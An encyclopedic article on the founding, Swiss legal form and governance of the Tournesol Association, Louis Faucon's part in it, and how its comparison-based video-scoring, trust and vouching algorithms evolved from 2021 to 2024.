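# Louis Faucon and the founding and governance of the Tournesol Association

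## From discussions at EPFL to a volunteer project, before April 2021

Tournesol (French for "sunflower") is a free website and browser extension that recommends YouTube videos. Its recommendations come from its users, who compare videos two at a time and indicate which deserves a wider audience. According to Tournesol, the extension shows these recommendations on YouTube's home page even to people without a Tournesol account. The project grew out of discussions among researchers at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. The Tournesol Association, a Swiss nonprofit, has run it since April 2021.

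Louis Faucon was one of those researchers. He was a doctoral student at EPFL working on teaching software while the project took shape, and his name is second of the sixteen on the 2021 white paper that presented the platform. The project's public face is Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who runs the YouTube science channel Science4All. Polytechnique Insights lists him as Tournesol's co-founder and president.

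### Viewing time and the alignment problem

A recommender is an algorithm that chooses which items to show to a user. In 2018, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said that 70% of YouTube viewing results from recommendations. Hoang and his colleague El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi emphasized that figure in their 2019 book, which EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI* describes.

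A recommendation algorithm needs a quantity to maximise. Viewing time is easy to measure and brings in advertising money, but it is a poor measure of what viewers want. In an invented example, a calm explanation keeps viewers watching for ten minutes, while an angry political video keeps them for five but leads one in ten to watch two more hours of similar videos. The expected viewing time is ten minutes for the explanation and seventeen for the political video, so an algorithm that maximises viewing time recommends the political video. It does so even if every viewer who watched the extra two hours regrets it, because it doesn't measure regret.

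The white paper *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) describes a gap between people's preferences, which they follow instinctively, and their "volitions", which are what they would prefer to prefer. It uses "alignment problem" to mean the task of giving an algorithm an objective that is safe and desirable to pursue. The term comes from research on the dangers of advanced AI, and the EPFL group deliberately applied it to software already in use. El-Mhamdi told EPFL that people worry about a future AI that nobody can switch off, while millions already cannot put down their phones because apps have learned how to hold their attention.

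Outsiders cannot easily establish how far YouTube's recommender fits this picture, since the company does not let them inspect it. VentureBeat, a technology news site, cites a 2019 analysis in which Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google computer scientist, found the recommender promoting a misleading Russia Today video with only 50,000 views over hundreds of more popular videos. This is evidence of bad recommendations, but it does not show that viewing time caused them.

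### The EPFL group and the first website

Hoang told VentureBeat in 2022 that Tournesol resulted from five years of discussions with EPFL colleagues on the safety and ethics of large-scale algorithms, and that he and a few friends then spent a year developing the platform in their spare time before they created the association. This is one founder's recollection. Counting back a year from April 2021 puts the start of programming in about the spring of 2020, which fits documents from the time reasonably well. The earlier discussions are less well documented before the 2019 book.

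By then the group was named Robustly Beneficial. The Robustly Beneficial Wiki says the group met regularly at EPFL, and lists Hoang, El-Mhamdi and Faucon as its main authors. It calls YouTube arguably the most important case of AI ethics today. The group also made a podcast, Robustly Beneficial, on a different research paper each week, and two episodes covered ideas that went into Tournesol. One was about Lucas Maystre's EPFL thesis on learning people's preferences from comparisons. The other was about WeBuildAI, a project in which people affected by an algorithm help design it. A "Louis", almost certainly Faucon, joins Hoang and El-Mhamdi in episodes on misinformation, on the competition between pro- and anti-vaccination views online, and on a proposed course in "computable philosophy".

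Hoang had written a proposal for Tournesol by 2020. The best evidence for when the public website opened is *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. According to the post, the researchers had launched the site "last month". The post mentions Google's trillion-parameter language model, which dates from January 2021, and another forum post linked to the post on 25 February. The site therefore opened in December 2020 or January 2021, about three or four months before the association existed.

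### Faucon's research

In 2019, AMLD, a machine-learning conference at EPFL, listed Faucon among its speakers as a doctoral student under Pierre Dillenbourg in CHILI, a laboratory for computer-supported learning. Dillenbourg is a co-author of all eight entries in Faucon's EPFL publication record.

In his thesis, *Learning Analytics for Adaptive and Self-Improving Learning Environments for Inductive Teaching*, Faucon (2021) asked how software can adapt to students who learn by induction, working out a rule from examples. He developed a mechanism for large classrooms that estimates and predicts students' progress in real time so that the teacher can adjust. He also proposed a self-improving algorithm based on Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the results so far. It therefore increasingly favours what works while still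 experimenting. In an experiment in which 222 students sorted images into categories, he found that people rely on different features and that negative feedback changes their habits only briefly.

Faucon was building systems that chose what to show a person and learned from the response, in order to maximise learning outcomes. This work was not about social media, but its similarity to social media recommendation systems is easy to see.

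A hobby project brought him closer to Hoang. In a LessWrong post, *Bayes-Up*, Faucon presented a multiple-choice quiz app inspired by Hoang's writing on "Bayesian examination". Players give a probability to each answer instead of picking one, and the app marks them by a quadratic "proper" scoring rule, under which they expect to score best by reporting their true beliefs. On a yes-or-no question, for example, suppose a player believes "yes" with probability q but reports p. If the penalty is the squared error, the player's expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest exactly when p = q. Tournesol's designers later similarly wanted voting rules under which nobody should gain by misreporting a judgment.

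On his GitHub profile, Faucon describes his aim as "improving the quality of information that grabs billions of hours of human attention". There seems to be no talk, essay or interview in which he alone sets out his views on recommenders or Tournesol, so those views have to be inferred from work he signed with others.

### The public-health article

The fullest such statement is *Recommendation Algorithms, a Neglected Opportunity for Public Health*, an article by Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi in the *Revue Médecine et Philosophie*. The issue is dated 2020, although the white paper cites the article as 2021. The article argues that recommenders already matter more for health than the drug-discovery and diagnostic systems that dominate discussion of medical AI.

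They begin with the reach of social media. Internet users spent an average of 144 minutes a day on it in 2019, and recommenders determine much of what users see there. The authors then cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users as evidence that this exposure changes people. By their summary, removing a tenth of the negative posts from a feed led users to post slightly more positive things within a week. This small effect on the tone of posts supports the claim that a feed can shift behaviour, but leaves open whether it can affect anyone's health.

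The next step is to treat information as medicine. For obesity, mental illness, and COVID-19 before the vaccines, what patients know and the habits they adopt are among the best treatments available. But knowledge alone is not enough. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis found that hand-washing sharply cut deaths from childbed fever, but he explained it badly and failed to persuade his colleagues.

Messages therefore have to suit their audience, and this is the point for which Hoang and colleagues give their most concrete evidence. In one trial, French public-service spots urging people to eat five fruits and vegetables a day had a negative effect on what teenagers ate. In another, 65% of teenagers who had read about the social risks of obesity chose a healthy snack, against 55% of those who had read about the health risks. In a third, about half of the subjects bought condoms after reading about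 AIDS if they had first written about a value important to them, compared with about a quarter of those who had written about an unimportant one. Recommenders already match messages to people, and Hoang and colleagues suggest that platforms and health agencies search together for the messages that work, using "multi-armed bandit" methods, which include Thompson sampling. The passage is close to Faucon's thesis, but that is not enough to credit him with it, because the article does not record who wrote which parts.

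The authors contrast this promise with the present harm. Even a true story, such as one about a child who died some months after a vaccination, can mislead badly. On Instagram, posts tagged with suicide draw more engagement than others. Stories of suicide seem to raise the risk for those exposed to them, while stories of people who had suicidal thoughts but did not act on them may lower it. A recommender therefore can't rely on engagement alone to decide which kind to promote.

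Their remedy requires identifying experts, giving them an interface that takes little effort to use, and combining their conflicting judgments by some form of vote. The article names Tournesol as a proposal to do all of this. The large platforms would then have to use the results, so the authors ask health organisations to declare publicly that beneficial recommenders are a top priority. These declarations would create pressure that leads to investment, which might in turn lead to deployment.

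That last chain is the weakest part of the case, and the article offers it as a "reasonable hope". The article also concedes that misinformation spreads in WhatsApp groups, which have no recommender, that users may leave a stricter platform for a laxer one, and that agreement on who counts as an expert will be hard to reach on questions with a moral side. The UK's Faculty of Public Health has since, or independently, taken half of the position the article sought. Its undated consultation response warns that the platforms' revenue model encourages engagement-based recommendation, whereas the article had hoped above all for interest in the opportunity.

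### Why the founders put data first

In the white paper, Hoang and colleagues make a more general and technical argument. Influential algorithms learn from data, so whoever controls the data influences the algorithm. Most of the data comes from the open web, where anyone can write anything under any number of names. They note that Facebook removed some six billion fake accounts in a year. An attacker can therefore "poison" the data with manipulative material. Researchers have developed "Byzantine-resilient" learning methods, which withstand a minority of malicious sources, but no method can protect against a malicious majority. Hoang and colleagues conclude that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted". Since they knew of no large, secure dataset of human ethical judgments, they held that no safe learning algorithm could yet exist and that the first step must be to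 collect such a dataset.

The warning about trust is sound, at least where someone has a motive to attack. The priority does not follow from it.

Secure data can still be the wrong data for training a recommender. If YouTube verified every account and threw out every fake view, its viewing logs would be authentic, but a recommender trained on them would still maximise viewing time. The case for Tournesol also needs the premise that the data should record what people think ought to be recommended, not merely what they watched. The white paper supplies this premise in its discussion of volitions, but the point is separate from security and probably matters more.

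It also does not follow that the dataset must come before other measures. Hoang, commenting on a forum as len.hoang.lnh, thought a near-perfect recommender was technically far out of reach but expected that many small changes could bring large improvements. The public-health article mentions some that platforms had already made, such as recommending fewer conspiracy theories and adding links to the World Health Organization beside videos. These changes did not require a secure database of judgments.

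The white paper also acknowledges problems with the quality of the judgments. Checking email addresses does not rule out fake accounts and shuts out most potential contributors. Young, technically minded men will probably be overrepresented, and many contributors will judge videos without thinking through what happens when millions of people see them. The white paper also calls it unclear how best to use the database for alignment once it exists. On this evidence, a secured set of human judgments seems to be one necessary part of a recommender that could resist manipulation and serve what people want on reflection, but the argument does not support the claim that it is the foundation of any safe algorithm.

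### The reception on LessWrong

*Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* was written by a sympathetic outsider, who thanked Hoang for comments on the draft. It asks whether Tournesol matters for AI alignment as that forum usually understands it, where the worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what humans can do. According to the post, Hoang thought it highly probable that YouTube's algorithm would reach that level within about ten years. The author gave this a lower probability but no longer found it ridiculous. YouTube profits from every improvement in its recommender, receives 500 hours of new video a minute, and can draw on Google's money and researchers.

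The author fears a danger like that of the "Predict-O-Matic", an imagined prediction machine that learns to make its forecasts come true. A recommender that shows people polarising videos may create an audience that looks for more of them. Each recommendation has only a weak influence, but YouTube makes billions of them.

One commenter replied that polarisation had a simpler explanation: a divisive video is likely to lead the same person to watch more, so an algorithm could promote it without predicting any effect on society. The commenter added that influencing the future does not improve a model's score when the model is scored on how well it predicts past data. The author agreed about that kind of training, but answered that the problem would return with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its own actions.

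Another commenter estimated that YouTube might need about thirty times the revenue to pay for a model a hundred times larger. This seemed implausible to the commenter, who became less sure of it after writing it out. The same person also made a simpler objection, that YouTube was not trying to build an AGI and a rich company that was trying would get there first. This objection has held up better. Hoang's ten years are not over, but the most capable general models so far have come from companies that set out to build them.

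The post's other, independent argument is that a large public collection of considered judgments, including the errors and attacks found in real data, would let alignment researchers test methods for learning human values under realistic conditions. This is the stronger reason to take an interest in Tournesol, but it holds only if enough people contribute. One reader objected that online ratings are full of misclicks and nonsense, and proposed a button for disputing other people's ratings. Someone on the Tournesol side replied that the current algorithms were "by no means a final solution" and hoped the database would attract researchers who could devise better ones.

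The author passed on a request for programmers who knew React and Django, the tools behind the website, to work on the site and an Android app. Hoang considered this most important for Tournesol to reach many people.

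## The founding of the association in 2021 and its legal rules

In February 2021, when Hoang was looking for programmers, Tournesol had a website but no organisation of its own that could hire anyone or hold money. Researchers who wanted to collaborate had to write to Hoang's personal email address, which *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* provided. By the end of May the project had an association, a public code repository and a browser extension. No founding minutes have been found, so the order of events is based on Hoang's recollection and on dates that software services recorded automatically.

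### The spring of 2021

The earliest of these dates is 23 March. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists it as the creation date of Tournesol's main repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The website had opened two or three months earlier, so programming must have begun before that date. The developers may have moved existing code from elsewhere or begun a new version.

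The association followed in April. Hoang told VentureBeat that he and his friends created it "to support the platform", but he did not give the day. On 26 April someone set up a second repository, which Ecosyste.ms describes as a place to record and label issues unrelated to code. Its files take up less than four kilobytes and last changed 71 minutes after it was created, but it had nine open issues in 2024, so people did use it a little. People seem to have talked mainly on Discord, a chat service where the white paper invites readers to discuss bugs and new features publicly.

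On 27 April the project opened a publisher account on the Firefox extensions site, according to Mozilla's *Tournesol-app*. The extension may have come out on a different date, but it was available by about a month later. The white paper, which includes statistics from 27 May, shows it working in both Chrome and Firefox.

The group could have taken these two administrative steps on consecutive days because it had just formed an association, or equally because it was preparing to release an extension. Both accounts use the name "tournesol-app", and neither mentions the association. The white paper is the earliest of these documents to name it, so the association existed by about the end of May. The more precise date of April depends on Hoang's word. He was in a good position to know, and nothing contradicts him.

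*Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* linked to a white paper in February, before the May version, and Hoang and colleagues said they would update theirs every few months. The May version's author list therefore shows who was involved shortly after the founding, but a different group may have written the first version.

### Who founded it

Hoang is the only founder these sources name. VentureBeat calls him one of Tournesol's co-founders, and SICT Doctoral School's *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, a speaker's biography, credits him with co-founding the platform. Neither source identifies the "few friends". The group that legally founded the association in April 2021 may also have differed from the group that built the website in 2020.

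VentureBeat attributes the founding to "a team" at EPFL, but only six of the white paper's sixteen authors give EPFL as an affiliation. Fifteen list the Tournesol Association. Four of these also list research institutions in France or Morocco, and five list the association alone: Faucon, Aidan Jungo, Sergei Volodin, Isabela Constantin and Chris Vossen. The remaining author, Ben Crulis, was at the University of Tours.

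No source seems to name Faucon as a founder or officer of the association, but the papers show that he was closely involved. The white paper lists him second, after Hoang. Since the order is not alphabetical, his position probably reflects a large contribution, but the paper does not explain the order or describe each person's work.

Faucon's affiliation with the association is weaker evidence than it looks. In the public-health article, Hoang and colleagues had listed him at EPFL. According to EPFL's *Louis Pierre Faucon*, an undated directory page that appears to be his, he is no longer there. Academic authors normally name an institution, so a researcher who has left a university for an employer unrelated to the work might well name the association for lack of anything else. Four other authors also named it, so the affiliation does not distinguish Faucon from them.

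Faucon also co-wrote a later technical paper with Hoang and others on how Tournesol turns comparisons into scores. They submitted it on 30 October 2022 and revised it on 15 August 2023. Eight of the nine authors list the association as an affiliation, and Faucon, who is fifth, again lists it as his only one. Everyone after Hoang is in alphabetical order, so this time Faucon's position is not informative.

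Only Hoang, Faucon and Jungo are on both author lists. El-Mhamdi is not on the second, where Hoang lists an organisation called Calicarpa instead of EPFL. Faucon's presence on the second list does not show that he was still active in the project in 2023, since authorship can recognise earlier work.

None of this shows whether Faucon was a founder or an officer. A person can help create a Swiss association, or be appointed to office under its rules, without writing a paper, and a volunteer can write code and papers without joining. In the technical paper, Hoang and colleagues mention "Tournesol's managers", who decide which email domains to trust, but do not name them. Faucon had worked with Hoang before, so he may well have been among the "few friends", but without the minutes this is a guess.

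### What Swiss law says about associations

Articles 60 to 79 of the Swiss Civil Code govern associations. The French-language legal guide myright.ch defines an association as a group of people or organisations that come together for the long term to pursue a particular purpose, usually a non-profit one. An association may trade as long as its purpose is not to make money for its members. The guide counted about 80,000 associations in Switzerland in 2010, nearly half of them in sport.

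Two people are enough to found an association. They need written statutes that set out its purpose, resources and organisation, and make clear that the founders want it to exist as a body in its own right. Once the statutes are in writing, the association is a legal person, with rights and obligations separate from those of its members. It does not need state approval or registration to become one.

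The founding of the Tournesol Association is hard to document partly because an association may exist for years without an entry in any public register, and its statutes need not name the founders. According to myright.ch, the founders' names must appear in the minutes of the founding meeting or on its attendance list. Those records would show whether Faucon was a founder. Either the founders or the committee must sign the statutes, so the statutes might not show this even if someone published them.

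According to the guide, article 61 requires an association to register in the commercial register if it runs a commercial operation or if the law obliges it to have its accounts audited. Registration is optional for other associations. The guide uses figures from 2010, and later amendments may have added further cases. In April 2025, Google's extension store listed Tournesol as a developer that had not identified itself as a trader. That label concerns consumer rights in the European Union and does not establish whether the association has to register in Switzerland.

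The general meeting of members is the association's highest authority. It adopts and amends the statutes, supervises the other bodies and can dissolve the association, and the statutes cannot remove these powers. The committee usually calls the meeting, but a fifth of the members can also require one under article 64.

The committee runs the association's affairs and represents it. Article 69a requires the committee to keep accounts, and the statutes set its size. myright.ch also says that a committee needs at least a president and a vice-president, but the site cites no article for this rule. It does cite one for most of its other rules, so this claim is less secure. An association must have an outside audit only if it exceeds certain limits on assets, turnover and staff, or if a member who is personally liable for its debts asks for one.

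Members are not normally liable in this way, because since 2005 article 75a has limited responsibility for an association's debts to its own assets, unless the statutes provide otherwise. This helps volunteers who run a public website. If a group without legal personality hires a developer or rents a server, somebody has to sign the contract personally. This mattered in practice by May 2021, when the association was looking for money to pay developers.

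VentureBeat calls the organisation the "Tournesol Foundation", although Hoang calls it an association in the same article. Swiss law distinguishes the two. A foundation, under articles 80 and following, consists of assets dedicated to a particular purpose and has no members. An association can start without money, but it needs members, who can change its rules. An association that turns mainly to collecting and distributing funds can convert itself into a foundation by transferring its assets to a new one. Nothing suggests that Tournesol has done so, and the 2025 extension listing still names the Tournesol Association as the publisher.

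The legal form also separates contributors, who compare videos on the platform, from members, who govern the association. Under the Civil Code, contributors have no say at the general meeting, however many comparisons they have made, unless the association has also admitted them as members. The general meeting can change the statutes and supervise the committee, and all members belong to it, even those who have never compared videos. Whoever controls the association can therefore, in principle, change how the platform counts contributors' judgments.

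### The association's own rules

No copy of the Tournesol Association's statutes has been found, nor have any minutes or a list of its committee members. These documents may be on the project's wiki or website, and the commercial register would name the officers if the association has registered. Without a copy of the statutes, we can tell from the Civil Code only what they could contain.

Hoang's phrase about supporting the platform is the most direct account of why the association exists. In the white paper, Hoang and colleagues describe a much larger ambition for Tournesol, which is to strengthen "intermediate bodies". These are institutions such as courts, newspapers, schools and health authorities, which stand between individuals in a large society and judge which messages to pass on. Hoang and colleagues argue that digital platforms have taken over much of this work. Twitter, Facebook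 and YouTube banned a sitting US president without waiting for a court, and during the COVID-19 pandemic platforms often ruled on health misinformation months before the World Health Organization did. Mariame Tighanimine, one of the fifteen authors affiliated with the association, had studied how internet platforms weakened the French media and trade unions during the yellow-vest protests. The white paper proposes algorithms that would let such institutions apply their judgment at the speed of social media, where billions of decisions are made each minute. The purpose clause in the association's statutes may include this aim, or it may cover only running a website.

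It is also unclear from the papers how Tournesol admits members or how they vote. The Civil Code lets each association decide whom to admit, and the statutes may create several classes of member. Unless the statutes provide otherwise, the general meeting admits new members. The association can charge a fee only if the statutes provide for one. Members can always leave after a period of notice, which the statutes may shorten. The statutes may also allow the association to expel a member without giving a reason, although it must hear the person first. Any of these choices would affect how open Tournesol's governance is. It could legally be a small association that admits only people its existing members approve, or it could admit every contributor who asks.

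The rules on dissolution matter more for Tournesol than for a typical club because of the data it holds. Members can dissolve an association at any time. It also dissolves automatically if it becomes insolvent or can no longer form a committee as its statutes require, and a judge can order its dissolution if its purpose is unlawful or immoral. The association then settles its debts and disposes of its property before it ceases to exist. Tournesol's property could include a database with contributors' private judgments, which, according to the white paper, only Tournesol's server can access. Contributors may have kept some comparisons private because those comparisons criticised a government or an employer. Well-drafted statutes should specify who would take charge of this data.

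The association's seat is probably in or near Lausanne, because the project began at EPFL, but this is unconfirmed. The white paper gives only "Switzerland", and the extension listing has an email address but no postal one. Swiss law does not require the statutes to name a seat. If they don't, the seat is wherever the association is administered. The statutes may also place it at the president's home, in which case it moves whenever the president changes.

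A search for the association's statutes is likely to turn up those of a different Association Tournesol, a Swiss-Ukrainian association for education and cultural exchange. Its bilingual statutes are on the website of Yverdon-les-Bains, a town north of Lausanne. Their first article cites the same part of the Civil Code, so a quick reader could easily mistake them for the video project's. Tournesol IT Services Sàrl has a name that sounds closer to software, but it is a limited-liability company, not an association.

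## Open code and the rules for counting votes, 2021 to 2023

The association's members and committee can in principle change how the platform counts judgments, but in everyday use power over the recommendations is more spread out. Contributors choose which videos to compare and how to judge them. The code turns their comparisons into scores, and Tournesol's managers choose the code's settings and decide which email addresses to trust. Outsiders can check much of this process because the code and many of the comparisons are public.

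### Code, licences and public data

In 2024 Tournesol had eight public repositories on GitHub. The main one contains the website's code, which the association describes as free and open source. Ecosyste.ms records a licence file for this repository but classifies the licence only as "other", probably because the file does not match a standard text. The exact terms for reusing the code are therefore unconfirmed.

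The terms are clearer for Solidago, the library of scoring software. Its name is short for "solid algorithmic governance" and is also the botanical name for goldenrod. The readme file, Tournesol's *Solidago*, places the library under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), version 3 or later. Anyone may use, change and redistribute the library, and may build it into a program with a different licence. People who distribute a changed version must keep it under the LGPL, but those who only run one on their own server don't have to publish their changes.

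Anyone can propose a change on GitHub by opening a "pull request", but someone with permission must merge it into the main branch. When a new version number of Solidago reaches that branch, an automatic process publishes it as a release. It is unclear who has permission to merge. In March 2025 the main repository had a guide for contributors, a code of conduct and a security policy, but Ecosyste.ms lists no governance file and no "code owners" file, which would name the people responsible for reviewing each part of the code.

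One pull request gives some idea of the procedure. In May 2024 amatissart (2024), a project member who is probably the technical papers' co-author Adrien Matissart, proposed a documentation website for Solidago. The pull request's checklist includes explaining the change, reading the development guidelines and checking that the automatic tests pass. It doesn't include approval by a second person, although GitHub has a separate setting that can require it.

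These records contain no code change attributed to Faucon. The repositories' commit history links each change to an account, so it could show whether he made any.

The public dataset contains a comparison only if the contributor chose to judge both videos publicly. In the 2021 white paper, Hoang and colleagues offer these data under CC BY-SA, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse and adapt them, including commercially, as long as they credit the source and share any adapted version under the same terms. It is unconfirmed whether this licence applies to the current dataset.

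The white paper also contains a request not to use the data for "advertisement targeting", especially if the advertising is bad for contributors or humanity. The request is not a condition of the licence, so an advertising company that followed the rules on credit and sharing could ignore it without breaching the licence, although data-protection law might still restrict the company's use of the data. A ban on commercial use would have given the request more force, but it would also have made the data harder for YouTube to use, and the founders wanted large platforms to use Tournesol's results.

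### The scoring rule of 2021

In 2021, contributors compared videos by moving a slider between 0 and 100. The main question was which video deserved a wider audience, but contributors could also compare them on nine optional criteria, such as reliability and clarity. People browsing the website could choose how much each criterion counted in their own list.

For each criterion, the algorithm calculated an individual score for every video that a contributor had compared, and a global score for every video. It chose the scores that minimised a total penalty with three parts:

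- a penalty for individual scores that did not fit the contributor's own comparisons;
- a penalty of w|θ − ρ| for each contributor and video, where θ is the individual score, ρ is the global score and w is the contributor's weight;
- a penalty of ρ² for each video, which kept global scores close to zero until enough people had judged the video.

A contributor's weight on a video was w = R/(3 + R), where R is the number of comparisons they had made involving that video. Three comparisons gave half of the maximum influence, nine gave 75%, and 97 gave 97%.

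This limited the influence of very active contributors in two ways. Repeated comparisons of the same video soon added little weight, and the weight could never exceed 1. The penalty also grew in proportion to the distance between the individual and global scores, not to its square, so an extreme score pulled on the global score no harder than a moderate one on the same side. Hoang and colleagues call this principle "one voter, one unit force".

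The two penalties that contain ρ determine the size of the limit. Their sum is smallest when 2ρ equals the total upward pull minus the total downward pull, so a single contributor could move a video's global score from zero to at most w/2. That is 0.25 after three comparisons and 0.375 after nine. As more people judged a video, the ρ² penalty had less effect and the global score approached the median of their individual scores.

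Hoang and colleagues argued that the rule prevented the most active contributors from having "an uncontrollable influence on global scores". It did limit each person's influence on any single video, but not how many videos one person could influence. Someone who compared each of a thousand videos nine times had 75% of the maximum influence on each of them. Active contributors also largely decided which videos had scores.

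The white paper acknowledges other weaknesses. An existing theorem about honest voting did not quite apply to Tournesol's algorithm, so the paper claims only "a reasonable amount" of protection against people who misreport their judgments. A slider left in the middle had no effect on the individual scores, although the contributor presumably meant that the two videos were about equally good. The algorithm also did not correct for differences in how contributors used the slider. One contributor, aidjango, kept it near the middle, while another, le_science4all, often moved it towards the ends, so their scores could differ even when they agreed.

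The most important restriction was that only verified contributors affected the global scores. Verification depended mainly on having an email address at a trusted domain. The white paper describes an early form of vouching, in which an account would become verified once it had received enough support. The association later replaced the all-or-nothing verified status with a graded one.

### From an email address to a trust score

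In the August 2023 version of their technical paper, Hoang and colleagues describe a system that first gives each contributor a trust score between 0 and 1. Contributors who confirm an address at a trusted email domain, such as epfl.ch or who.int, start with 0.8, because a university or employer has in effect vouched for the people it gives addresses to. Everyone else starts with zero, including Gmail and Proton Mail users, because one person can easily create many accounts on those services.

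Contributors can then gain trust when others vouch for them. Vouching for an account means declaring that it belongs to a real person with no other active account. It does not mean that the person is an expert or has good judgment.

Each vouch from a contributor who has vouched for n people has a weight of 1/(n + 5). This formula limits the total trust a contributor can give, and the 5 keeps each new vouch from taking much trust away from earlier recipients when the contributor has vouched for only a few people. If every vouch had a fixed weight, an attacker could create unlimited trust by vouching for more and more fake accounts. If contributors had to divide a fixed amount of trust among the people they vouched for, they would be reluctant to vouch for anyone new because earlier recipients would lose trust.

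The algorithm multiplies a vouch's weight by the voucher's trust and by a decay factor of 0.8, then adds the result to the recipient's starting trust, up to a maximum of 1. Since vouchers may also gain trust from others, it repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

Suppose a contributor has a trust score of 0.8 from an epfl.ch address, and nobody has vouched for them. They vouch for five people who have no other trust. Each vouch has a weight of 1/(5 + 5) = 0.1, so each person receives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064. The five people receive 0.32 in total, and the voucher keeps the full 0.8. If the contributor had vouched for only one person, that person would have received about 0.107.

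### The limit on one contributor's vouches

Hoang and colleagues prove a limit on how much trust one contributor can create by vouching. If all of a contributor's vouches are removed and everyone's trust is recalculated, the changes add up to at most β/(1 − β) times the contributor's own recalculated trust, where β is the decay factor. With β = 0.8, the limit is four times that trust. Since nobody's trust exceeds 1, no contributor can create more than 4 units.

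The limit comes from adding up the trust passed on at each step. A contributor can pass on at most 0.8 of their trust, the recipients can pass on at most 0.8 of that, and so on. The sum 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … approaches 4. An attacker could approach the limit by vouching for many fake accounts that each vouch for many others. The contributor in the example has a limit of 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, but creates only 0.32 trust if the five recipients vouch for nobody.

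The theorem does not limit groups, so ten people who work together can create up to ten times as much trust as one. More seriously, it does not protect against fake accounts at a trusted email domain. Someone who gained control of such a domain and created a hundred accounts would start with 80 units of trust, and each account could then vouch for others. The white paper had already warned that hackers might take over a domain whose owner was honest.

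*Solidago*, the technical paper by Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022), tests the whole system on simulated users in its September 2024 revision. The untrustworthy users in the simulation judged videos against the general preference of the others. As the share of trustworthy users rose, the calculated scores matched the true ones better. Stricter limits on individual influence helped when many users were untrustworthy, but reduced accuracy when most were trustworthy. The tests used only 30 users at a time. They also assumed that everyone with a trusted email address was trustworthy, so they provide little evidence about an attack through a trusted domain.

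### From trust to a voting right

A trust score is not yet a voting right. Tournesol's users wanted contributors without trust to have some influence too, so the algorithm calculates a minimum voting right for each video. It does this in three steps:

1. It adds up the trust scores of everyone who compared the video, counting only half of the trust of those who judged it privately. Call the total T.
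2. It sets an allowance of 2 + 0.1T. This is the most that the minimum may add to the total voting rights on the video.
3. It finds the highest minimum, up to 1, that stays within the allowance.

A contributor's voting right on the video is the higher of their trust score and this minimum. The algorithm then halves it if they judged the video privately.

For example, suppose ten contributors with a trust score of 0.8 and a hundred accounts with no trust all compare a video publicly. T is 8, so the allowance is 2.8 and each untrusted account has a voting right of 0.028. If an attacker increased the number of untrusted accounts to ten thousand, those accounts would still share only 2.8, against 8 for the trusted contributors.

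The protection is weaker for videos that few people have compared, because the allowance is never less than 2. If only two untrusted accounts have compared a video, each gets the maximum voting right of 1. At least three contributors with a trust score of 0.8 are needed to outweigh a crowd of untrusted accounts, with total voting rights of 2.4 against 2.24.

A separate rule partly makes up for this. By the 2024 revision, Tournesol recommended only videos with a global score of at least 20, on a scale from −100 to 100. Each unit of voting right can move a score by at most 0.1 before the algorithm converts it to this scale. With total voting rights of 2, the highest possible displayed score is 100 × 0.2/√(1 + 0.2²), or about 19.6, so at least three contributors must compare a video before Tournesol can recommend it.

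Untrusted accounts share at most 2 when nobody else has compared the video, so they cannot reach a score of 20 by themselves, however many there are. But if one of the five people in the vouching example joined them, with a trust score of 0.064, the total could rise to about 2.07 and the highest possible score to 20.3. The limit would then no longer rule out such an attack, though the attack might still fail.

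### Changes to the scoring, 2023 to 2026

The system described in August 2023 replaced R/(3 + R) with an estimate of how uncertain each individual score was. An uncertain score had little effect unless it was far from the global score. More comparisons reduced the uncertainty, so they still increased a contributor's influence, but with diminishing returns. For videos that a contributor judges to be about equally good, the published formula gives an uncertainty of 1 after three comparisons and 0.5 after twelve.

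The new version also corrected two weaknesses of the 2021 rule. A slider left in the middle now brings the two videos' scores closer together. The algorithm puts contributors' scores on a common scale by comparing how different people scored the same videos, which gives some influence back to the most active contributors. It bases the scale on up to 100 people who have compared the most videos among contributors with a trust score of at least 0.1, then adjusts everyone else's scores to match theirs. In 2023, Hoang and colleagues said they favoured accuracy over security in this step because few contributors were active and the scaling did not seem very critical.

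Tournesol also changed how it treats videos that nobody had compared. Contributors mostly choose good videos, so a video with an average score on Tournesol is better than an average YouTube video. Jakylla (2023) reported on a user-run forum on 21 August 2023 that a "presumption of non-recommendability" had taken effect that morning, after the development team announced it the week before. The technical paper describes a corresponding adjustment, which shifts the scale so that a score of zero, the default for an unrated video, falls at the level of the bottom 15% of rated videos.

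The largest change of principle was in how individual scores are combined. The August 2023 paper used a form of median. The 2024 revision uses the 20% quantile, roughly the score that four-fifths of the voting rights equal or exceed. If seven of ten contributors with equal voting rights give a video a high score and three give it a low one, the median is high but the 20% quantile is low. A minority with a little over a fifth of the voting rights can therefore keep a video's combined score low.

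Hoang and colleagues chose this rule to favour videos that most people consider good over videos that half of the community loves and the other half hates. They tested different quantiles on 484 videos, each with at least 100 comparisons from at least ten contributors. The videos that fell furthest in the rankings were political or about divisive subjects such as eating meat. The rule may make propaganda harder to promote, but it also makes it harder to recommend an accurate video that a determined minority dislikes.

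The rules on trust and voting rights seem to have changed little since then. Tournesol's *Pipeline*, a page of Solidago's documentation, still listed the same main values in June 2026, including the starting trust of 0.8, the decay factor of 0.8 and the 20% quantile. These are the library's defaults, and the website could use different ones. The main text of the 2024 revision gives a starting trust of 1, but its simulations also use 0.8.

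### The powers that stay with people

Tournesol's managers choose the trusted email domains by hand. They publish the list, but contributors don't vote on it. A contributor has a trust score above zero only if they have an email address at one of these domains or a chain of vouches connects them to someone who does. If the managers added many universities and few trade unions, academics would have more influence, even though the algorithm treated every trusted address equally. In 2023, Hoang and colleagues identified governing the list "collaboratively and securely" as future work.

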